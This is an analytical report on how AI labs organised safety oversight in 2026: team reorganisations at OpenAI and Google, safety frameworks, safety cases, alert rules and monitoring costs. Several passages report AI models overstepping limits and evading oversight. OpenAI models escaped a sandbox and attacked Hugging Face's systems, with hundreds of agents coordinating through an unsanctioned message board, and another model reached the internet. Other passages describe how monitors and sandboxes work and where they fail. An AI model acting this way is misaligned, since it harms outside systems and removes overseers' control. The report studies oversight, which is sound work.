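Meta changed direction again in August. It released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and promised those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published at the same time, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued that concentrating AI in a few institutions was itself dangerous. On that view, releasing models widely reduces risk, whereas OpenAI had treated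 the release of GPT-2 as a risk to control.

Meta did not apply the policy to everything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights. In October, Meta announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

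Meta gave the open model extra safety training and said the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results in a model card but promised the full evaluation report for later. Releasing a model before the full report is riskier when its weights are open than when it runs only on Meta's servers, because Meta can't recall downloaded copies if the report reveals a problem. People who download the model can also retrain it, which may undo some of the safety training.

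Releasing model weights did not restore FAIR's old publication norm. A company can release weights, which let others use and modify a finished model, and still hold back papers that could explain how to build the next one. There is no public sign that Meta has dropped the extra review of FAIR's papers.

### Speed and spending

Meta's new division produced competitive models. Nolan reported that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model above Google's best available model. MSL had released Muse Spark nine months after its founding and three numbered updates by early September. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its rebuilt methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If so, Meta had improved its methods as well as buying more chips.

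The comparison with Google makes Meta look better than it should, though, because Google's flagship model was late and Google could enter only a smaller one. Google was back in first place by October.

The ranking also can't separate the effect of the new structure from that of Meta's spending. Besides its spending in 2025, Meta had a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). It was still recruiting from rivals in August 2026, when it hired the OpenAI researcher Luke Metz (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Expensive recruits could also leave quickly. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines who had joined Meta in autumn 2025, decided to leave in September 2026 after delaying his exit until the Muse launch (Albergotti,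 *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026).

If the structure did help, TBD Lab, a small group with first choice of new recruits, probably contributed more than FAIR's move towards products. Meta could test whether FAIR's move helped by showing which of FAIR's ideas went into Muse and how long that took.

Results since then suggest Meta has become better at building products. In November Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reported that Muse Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, based on Meta's estimates of its own costs. The harm from neglecting long-term research will take longer to appear. LeCun has said that the kind of AI he left to work on may need about a decade to mature.

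## Safety staff change managers at OpenAI and Google, 2026

Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the director of alignment and risk reported to the executive whose job was to make Meta's models competitive. In July OpenAI similarly put its safety teams under a vice-president of research. In August, by contrast, Google announced that it would move about 90 people who test models and study their effects from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. OpenAI and Google both said the changes would strengthen their safety work.

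### OpenAI puts safety under research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Zeff in Wired. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. She reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint that is critical of the arrangement.

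Chen's main reason was the faster pace of model development. The memo said that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen told Wired that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in "shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

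Frequent releases do make safety reviews harder to fit in. A four-week review, for example, would take up about 15 percent of the time between releases at a lab that releases a model every six months, but two-thirds at one that releases a model every six weeks. The second lab can shorten the review, hire more reviewers or do much of the checking during training. Checking during training works only if safety staff know what the builders are planning, which is Chen's argument for putting them together. But OpenAI had set the faster schedule itself, and it could also have released models less often.

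Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head and reported to Glaese. Zeff did not report that Heidecke had objected to the merger, and Heidecke may have left for another reason.

Several other people with safety jobs left at about the same time. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, told colleagues he was leaving in the same week as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources said OpenAI saw the summer's executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but the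 source may have been referring mainly to the revenue and operations chiefs, who also left.

aidatumpoint counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years and argued that the structure mattered more than the count. The count matters too, because a new head of safety has to learn why each test exists before defending it to an impatient colleague. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Weber and Camerer's experiment would lead one to expect some disruption, and OpenAI's version came during a busy period for releases.

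Earlier in the week of Heidecke's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its best model so far at long coding tasks. OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. This supports Chen's case, since alignment researchers who join a project early are more likely to prevent such behaviour. It also gives critics a reason to ask who could have held back its release.

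### The dispute over Preparedness

Heidecke's responsibilities had included OpenAI's preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. The OECD's incident database also lists the team as dissolved.

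OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better models), who all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the Financial Times story, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

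In both accounts, specialists continue the work under separate leaders for each kind of risk. The accounts differ only on whether those specialists still make up a team.

What happened to the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, gives the Financial Times's account some support. OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, and by August he was working on the implications of AI that improves itself. The spokesperson named no successor. Because the group has no head of its own and its members work on separate subjects, it is not much of a team in the ordinary sense.

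OpenAI has a stronger argument than TNW about who manages the specialists. TNW's original article, which it left unchanged below the denial, warned that people "inside the teams shipping the product" would now judge critical risks. If the specialists all report to the head of safety, their manager isn't a product manager, and the warning is at least partly wrong.

The change may have shortened the route for some warnings. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in late 2025, the job was inside Safety Systems, so a biologist's concern would probably have gone to the head of preparedness and then to the head of safety systems. Now the leader for biological and chemical risks can take it straight to Jain. But OpenAI no longer seems to have a senior person whose whole job is to compare catastrophic risks with one another, since Jain is also responsible for the rest of the company's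 safety work.

That could be a weakness when a danger falls between specialisms. OpenAI models under test had recently escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, as summarised in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, about 1,200 AI agents that could not complete their task built a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them, and 700 of them joined the attack. A cybersecurity specialist would recognise the break-in, but unplanned cooperation among hundreds of agents doesn't obviously belong to any of the three subjects on the spokesperson's list.

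The reorganisation looked bad because the two events were so close together, but OpenAI presented it as an improvement. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that its technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI also described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, so the streamlining probably affected managers and reporting lines.

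Some staff were less confident. CTech reported that one person had told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Jan Leike, who now works for a competitor, repeated his 2024 complaint that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

### Google moves a responsibility team to global affairs

Google planned to move about 90 people in its AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The plan became public in late August, when Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email announcing it.

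Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises the Journal's story, says that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. OpenAI's preparedness specialists run the same kind of tests for weapons risks, so the two companies put people with comparable jobs under very different managers.

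Team members told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. The Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, staff feared that with less access to the developers' work, they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused.

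Google denied that the reorganisation would affect its safety programmes. It said many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that it was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products" by bringing the responsibility teams closer together. Bringing them together is reasonable, because a company with dozens of AI products can easily end up with several teams writing conflicting rules. But the people who objected were worried about their distance from Gemini's developers, and being closer to other responsibility staff won't reduce it.

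Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary, reports that the team will keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources and that other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, will stay in the lab. Both details would limit the damage, but the summary gives no source for either. If both are correct, Google DeepMind kept much of its safety research and gave up one important group of testers.

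The announcement came about three weeks after Demis Hassabis handed over daily control of the lab. Fortune (2026) reported that staff had been hearing rumours for months that power was shifting to California, and that they described a "background pressure" of things moving to Mountain View. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the new leadership, Pichai's list of the teams that Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee did not include responsibility staff. They may have been left out because the memo was short, but Google may already have been planning to put them elsewhere.

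### Whether Google reversed its decision of 2024

In April 2024, Google had argued for moving responsibility staff the other way. Pichai told employees that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected this to clarify accountability and improve feedback between models, products and users. Earlier that year, Google had paused Gemini's image generator because it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Pichai did not say that this had prompted the move, but a reviewer working beside the builders might catch that kind of fault before a launch.

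Google clearly stopped following its 2024 reasoning for this team, but it is unknown how many of the 90 people moved out of DeepMind in 2026 had been moved into it in 2024. Pichai gave no names or numbers in 2024, and accounts of the 2026 move don't explain where the 90 people had worked before. DeepMind had employed its own ethics and responsibility staff since at least 2017, so the team could include them, people from Google Research and later recruits.

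In the same 2024 note, Pichai said that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing AI. Trust and Safety is also part of global affairs, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired article from early 2024. So Google was already placing some responsibility staff with the builders and others in global affairs, and in 2026 it moved more of them to global affairs.

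The Wired article also describes an earlier case, in which Google moved RESIN, a team that reviewed its AI projects for ethical problems, into the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022. Google said this would bring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some of the team feared that it would shift their work from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google. Less than two years later, Google broke up the team, and some employees worried that product development could become dangerously hasty. This doesn't prove that RESIN's reviews became more lenient under global affairs, but it does suggest that the objections of 2026 were more than a reaction to one unpopular announcement.

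### The case for integration

The table compares the two moves of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July | Announced in August for early September |
| Staff | The company's safety teams | About 90 people in AI responsibility |
| New division | Research | Global affairs |
| What else the division does | Trains models | Lobbies governments and handles public policy |
| Company's reason | Safety staff should influence decisions earlier | Responsibility teams should be closer together |
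| Main objection | Safety staff have less power to delay a release | Staff lose independence and sight of Gemini's development |

Chen's first argument for integration is that safety staff who share managers and meetings with model developers can hear about a new training method while it is still a plan and easy to change. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users supports this argument, since staff knew about the risk of sycophancy but the launch process had no test for it.

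However, safety staff can learn what the builders are doing without sharing a manager with them. A lab could give safety staff the right to attend planning meetings and read training records while somebody outside research decides their pay. The study of inventor commingling gives some support to this arrangement. Keeping that access is difficult, because a project leader in a hurry may not think to invite people from another department, and they can't object if they don't know about the meeting. Separately managed safety staff will therefore learn about some work later unless someone senior enforces their right of access.

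Early knowledge is more useful if safety staff can use it to influence a model's design. A tester who receives a finished model can approve it, reject it or ask for a patch. Someone who was present when the builders planned its training might have persuaded them to leave out dangerous documents or reward different behaviour.

People who help design a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works. A researcher who chose the filter for biology papers in March would have to admit a mistake to conclude in June that it failed. A lab can address this by having some safety staff build the defences and others attack them, but at OpenAI both groups would report to the same manager, Glaese. Chen promised safety staff influence over launches, but neither the memo nor the statement, as Zeff reported them, gave those staff a veto.

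The last part of the argument is that research can't treat safety as somebody else's problem when one executive is responsible for both. If a model causes harm, Glaese cannot blame another department for failing to warn her. Her background should help, because OpenAI gave the combined job to its head of alignment rather than someone who had worked only on capabilities.

This premise depends on the executive giving equal weight to delays and harms, which is hard because a late model comes up in every weekly meeting and a harm that careful testing prevented goes unseen. Combining the jobs can also make conflicts between them less visible. If the builders want to release on Monday and the testers want three more weeks, two managers of equal rank can't overrule each other, so an executive above them has to hear both sides. A single manager of both groups can settle the matter alone and may leave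 no record of the disagreement. OpenAI's approach also depends partly on Glaese's background in alignment, which the next person in the job may not share.

### The case for independence

Independence matters partly because staff who depend on the managers they judge are less free to object, as the Columbia investigators found at NASA. According to The Next Web, critics of the OpenAI merger similarly argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

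OpenAI's research managers refused Superalignment's requests for computing power even though it was a separate team. Critics can answer that Superalignment was never independent of those managers. But safety concerns have also slowed development under the merged structure. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level that the company called critical, according to TNW.

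The slowdown is only partly reassuring. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. It also came soon after a public failure, when nobody at the company would have wanted a second one, so the decision is weak evidence of how the same managers would treat a doubtful test result at a calmer time. Outsiders also can't count the objections that staff decide not to raise, so few arguments in a merged department may mean that it solved its problems early or that its testers learned to keep quiet.

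Supporters of independence also claim that it makes clear who is responsible for raising warnings. TNW argues that under the old arrangement a named team had to judge whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold that team to account afterwards. When several groups are each responsible for part of a judgement, each can reasonably assume that another has raised the alarm. Schuett raised the same worry about having several lines of defence.

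TNW also gives the best answer to this, which is that a company can file a central risk team's warnings without acting on them, because the people who write the assessments can't change the model. A cybersecurity specialist working with the engineers may get a flaw fixed in an afternoon, without waiting for a meeting about a central team's report. OpenAI can add that one person is still in charge, since all its specialists report to Jain.

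Jain's role largely settles who is responsible for a safety warning, but not what that person can do with it. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, and both Glaese and Chen are responsible for research. A head of safety who thinks a model is too dangerous to release therefore has to persuade two people with a stake in releasing it. Jain or the specialists could bypass them by going to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but only if they can do so directly and without permission. That access matters more than whether OpenAI still calls the specialists a team.

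The arguments for integration and independence can both be right, because integration determines what safety staff know and how early they know it, while independence determines what happens to them when they object. OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the builders without giving them a manager outside research. As a result, they probably learn about some problems earlier but have somewhat less freedom to object. That might still be worthwhile if they had previously been hearing about problems too late to fix them.

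### What Google's testers could lose

Google's decision is harder to defend as an exchange of this kind, because it could cost the responsibility team both access and independence.

The loss of access is easier to predict. Even if testers keep their computing power, as Daily News says they will, they will still need to learn from developers how a model has changed, and the team fears that it won't know what to ask. If Gemini's developers added a large collection of chemistry papers to the training data, for example, a tester who ate lunch with them would hear about it and write new questions on chemical weapons. A tester in another division would run last year's questions, get the same reassuring answers and miss the new ability.

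The effect on independence is less straightforward, but Google has a better case than its statement made. By the strict definition, moving the responsibility team to global affairs made it more independent. Kavukcuoglu now runs both Gemini's development and the Gemini app. If the team had stayed in the lab, it would have reported to him, the person with the most to lose from a delayed launch, whereas its managers in global affairs have no model to release.

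But the managers in global affairs work for a division that tries to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with AI and often that new rules should be light. A finding that Gemini gives useful advice on nerve agents, or that it worsens some users' mental health, would help people arguing for stricter rules. Even without suppressing such a finding, the managers could ask for another round of checks, delay a paper until after a vote or give the next study a smaller budget. Reuters reported similar pressure on Google's researchers in 2020, when the company began reviewing papers on sensitive topics.

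The pressure would probably affect the team's two main jobs differently. Weapons tests have a fairly clear purpose, and lobbyists gain nothing from a model that helps terrorists. Global affairs might even welcome strong tests it could show to governments. Studies of how chatbots affect people are more vulnerable to the pressure because their results are often uncertain, they concern a product with more than 950 million monthly users, and they do good mainly by being published or by leading to changes in that product.

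A team also gains little from being separate from the launch manager if it can't stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not identify any body at Google DeepMind with that power, so the responsibility team may have had only persuasion. Persuasion works best on people one sees every day, and after the move the team would have to influence Gemini's developers from another division.

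Google could prevent much of the harm without cancelling the move. It could give the team a written right to see training plans and early versions of each model, and let the team's head take serious findings to Alphabet's board without going through the executives who handle lobbying. It could also let the team publish its studies of users without approval from policy staff. Google neither promised nor ruled out any of these measures in the published parts of its statement.

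The staff whose transfers Google refused could also leave the company. Someone who can test a model for biological risks could do the same job at Anthropic or OpenAI, and Daily News reports that Google's move has already raised fears of departures. Each person who left would take knowledge of how Gemini behaves, which a replacement would find harder to learn while working in another division.

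## Reviews that join training, staff use and release, 2023–2026

In 2026, while OpenAI and Google were moving safety staff to new managers, OpenAI also rewrote its safety staff's procedures. Between August and November it published rules on whom to call when a model misbehaves in training, what researchers should document before they continue a run, and which checks to run before employees, and then the public, use a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable rules. A written rule can entitle a safety team to hold up a model regardless of whom the team reports to; without one, the team can only ask for a delay.

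### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone they designate. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The committee's power now rests on both the framework and the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. One of the 20 concessions is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit that oversees the company, and it can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, according to Not For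 Private Gain.

The same campaigners doubt that the committee can use this power well. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, everyone on the non-profit's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. The campaigners opposed the restructuring, but the overlap between the boards is on public record. A director who has approved the budget for a launch has to set that decision aside to judge the launch's safety impartially.

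Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and write up the results. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then decide together whether the evidence is good enough and whether to deploy the model. If "together" means that both must agree, the officer has something close to a veto. The officer also approves training decisions, checks that the policy has enough staff and money, receives reports of breaches, and must tell the board about serious ones.

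Before deployment, the two must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The policy does not require either body's consent.

The officer is not independent in the way the Columbia investigators wanted. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well and had the standing to object, but he was also one of the people responsible for improving them.

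Anthropic partly makes up for this with internal critics. The policy calls for comments on the test results from inside and outside the company, normally before the decision when the stakes are high. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with a critical review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The reviewers accepted the main conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Publishing the criticism makes it harder to treat the review as a formality, which Kroll and colleagues found happens to many devil's advocates.

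Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level", and "the appropriate corporate governance body" must find that case adequate. The February 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the reviews to some large-scale uses of models by its own staff. The framework gives examples of the deciding body instead of naming one, which may explain why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell who could halt a deployment.

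Labs revise these documents often, so the table gives the version of each.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Testing staff, internal critics and outside experts | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An "appropriate" governance body |
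| Can overrule | The board, through its safety committee | The board, using its ordinary powers | Nobody named |

### Twelve frameworks graded

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

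Governance had the widest spread. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would have scored 75 percent, but the median was 20 percent. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

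Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture, which covers matters such as whether leaders stress safety and whether staff can report problems without fear. The researchers graded what companies had put in writing and acknowledge that this may not match practice, so the low scores don't mean that eight labs have bad cultures. In Schein's terms, the researchers measured stated values and could not see the underlying assumptions. The scores do mean that a safety researcher at most of these companies couldn't point to a published commitment to protect staff who speak up.

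The wording of a framework now has legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It mostly covers models released outside the company. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which also covers models that only staff use and gives the Safety Advisory Group a larger role. Before that criticism appeared, OpenAI's notice introducing the new document had described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

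A company has good reason to promise regulators less than it intends to do, because a smaller promise is easier to keep. But this means OpenAI's checks on research and staff use depend largely on a document that it can violate without being fined.

### One model, three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI described its safeguards in the order they apply to a model. The following example uses a hypothetical model to show how the stages connect.

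Suppose OpenAI begins training the model in January. During research, the main danger is that the model might harm OpenAI's systems or, through them, someone else's. The model therefore runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no live internet connection. Monitors watch it, and OpenAI's strongest models keep attacking the sandbox to find weaknesses before the new model does. If a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

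By March the researchers want to let colleagues use the model for coding. This is a big step because employees will give the model access to real files and tools, and will soon stop checking everything it does. A review comes first. At this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment and then monitors its behaviour closely. A tester who finds that the model lies about finished work can ask for more training before any customer is waiting for the model.

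In May the company wants to release the model. The users will then include people outside the company who may try to misuse it, and a fault that appears once in a million conversations will appear every day. The second review has to cover filters, monitoring at scale and the tests in the *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group then makes its recommendation, and leadership decides.

In 2024, GPT-4o's testers had one week, shortly before a launch date that OpenAI had already set. In the invented case, testers see the model in January, March and May, and the first two times they are arguing about something that is easy to change. Spreading the decision over several reviews also means that reviewers in March may leave a doubt to those in May, who may assume their colleagues have already settled it, so someone has to carry each unresolved doubt from one review to the next.

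### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to pass doubts from one review to the next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats it as an argument that the developer must be able to defend for a particular use of the system. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can challenge a specific step.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to the decision to continue a training run, well before deployment. OpenAI grouped its advice under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

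A small invented example shows what such a document might contain. The claim is that two more weeks of training will not lead the model to harm anything outside its sandbox. The developers could support it with any of the arguments that, as Stelling and colleagues note, safety cases for frontier AI typically use:

| Argument | What the developers would claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model isn't skilled enough to do the harm | It fails most of a set of hacking tests |
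| Control | The safeguards would stop it if it tried | Attackers hired by the lab failed to get past them |
| Alignment | It is unlikely to try | It stayed within its instructions in tests that tempted it to break them |

Evidence for the first argument goes out of date fastest, because training is meant to make the model more skilled. Two weeks after a hacking test, the model is more capable than the version tested. A safety case for training therefore needs an expiry date or a list of events that would cancel it. OpenAI already does something similar for releases. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

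The guidelines' third heading, on investigating incidents, probably matters most to the relationship between teams. NASA's managers had classified foam strikes as a maintenance issue, so nobody had to explain them. Similarly, OpenAI staff noticed unusual activity by the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". If a run needs a written case to continue, an unexplained incident leaves that case incomplete, and the people who want to continue have to explain it.

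Safety cases have failed in other industries, usually because the people writing them already believed the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the safety case, which had become a paperwork exercise. An AI lab faces the same risk if the researchers who want to continue a training run also write the case for continuing it and nobody has the job of challenging that case. Anthropic's stress-testing team partly addresses this risk, and OpenAI would need an equivalent.

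### The alert rule

OpenAI's alert rule, from August 2026, covers what happens when something looks wrong during a run, unlike a safety case, which covers what people expect before the run starts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. These examine what the model did, its reasoning where that is available, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

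If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This wording is a little softer than an obligation, but it makes pausing the default.

Paging the teams together makes sense because each probably knows something the others need. Researchers can tell whether the experiment was supposed to produce the odd behaviour, security staff know what is on the other side of the boundary, and safety staff have seen how other models misbehaved. Paging everyone at once also prevents any one team's manager from hearing first and deciding whether to tell the others.

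Under the alert rule, doubt that remains after half an hour is enough to stop the work. By contrast, the launch of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o went ahead because the testers who thought it felt slightly off had no proof. The rule resembles the error budgets that Kroll and colleagues described, because OpenAI's managers agreed to it before they knew whose experiment it would interrupt.

A pause of ten minutes would satisfy the rule as written. OpenAI also didn't explain what happens if the research team is sure that an alarm is false and the safety team isn't, though "conclusively" suggests that the safety team's doubts should prevail. Nor did it say who has the authority to restart the work. Since July, safety and research staff have shared a boss who could settle either question informally.

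The three teams will probably take each alert seriously if they get one a month, but people will start dismissing alerts without investigating if they get five a night and every one is false.

Response time also limits what the new rule can do. An alert may take half an hour and the decision another half hour. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to every research job in which a model produces output, that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision. Nearly all of the hour is therefore spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or roughly 350 an hour. Even if everyone had followed the new rule perfectly, it would have limited an attack at that pace but would not have prevented it.

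Monitoring also works only where the monitors are running. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted to reporters that they were not running during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model, uses tools. Fixed rules like these are safer than asking each team to guess whether its model is dangerous enough to watch.

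### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated the overhead at about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, and said that it varied a lot between jobs. Inference compute is the computing a model uses to produce output. In reinforcement learning, the model uses it to attempt a task, and further computing then adjusts the model based on its score.

Suppose a run costs $80 million, of which $50 million pays for the model's attempts and $30 million for the learning. Monitoring the attempts adds $10 million, raising the total by 12.5 percent to $90 million. If the lab has no spare chips, monitoring lengthens the run instead, from a planned eight weeks to nine.

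For the company as a whole, the cost depends on how much of its computing the rule covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose that share. The possible range is wide:

| Monitored inference as a share of all the lab's compute | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 percent |
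| 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent |

A lab that also trains models and serves customers without this monitoring cannot reach the figure in the last row. The estimate in some coverage that the monitoring uses a fifth of OpenAI's machines is therefore too high.

The 20 percent figure matches OpenAI's 2023 pledge to alignment research, but that pledge was for a long-term research problem, whereas the monitoring protects current models while OpenAI builds them. Under the broad reading of the pledge that OpenAI gave the senators in 2024, the monitoring might count towards it. That would bring OpenAI closer to its target without giving any computing power to the kind of research Superalignment did.

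Unlike Superalignment's budget, the overhead is a required part of every covered job, so safety staff don't have to argue for chips every quarter.

### Work that the labs stopped or delayed

The best available test of these rules is whether work has stopped. The table lists the halts and delays that the two companies disclosed or that journalists reported in 2026, apart from two earlier or undated ones that Kolter described in court.

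| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | To strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring |
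| From 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Possible critical hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

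The August pauses were the first time OpenAI's framework visibly slowed a model. After internal tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier lab holding back a model specifically over hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level.

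OpenAI continued the Astra training and tests that met the new security requirements, and it moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. This gave safety researchers priority for at least a few weeks, whereas Superalignment's earlier requests for chips had lost out to other research.

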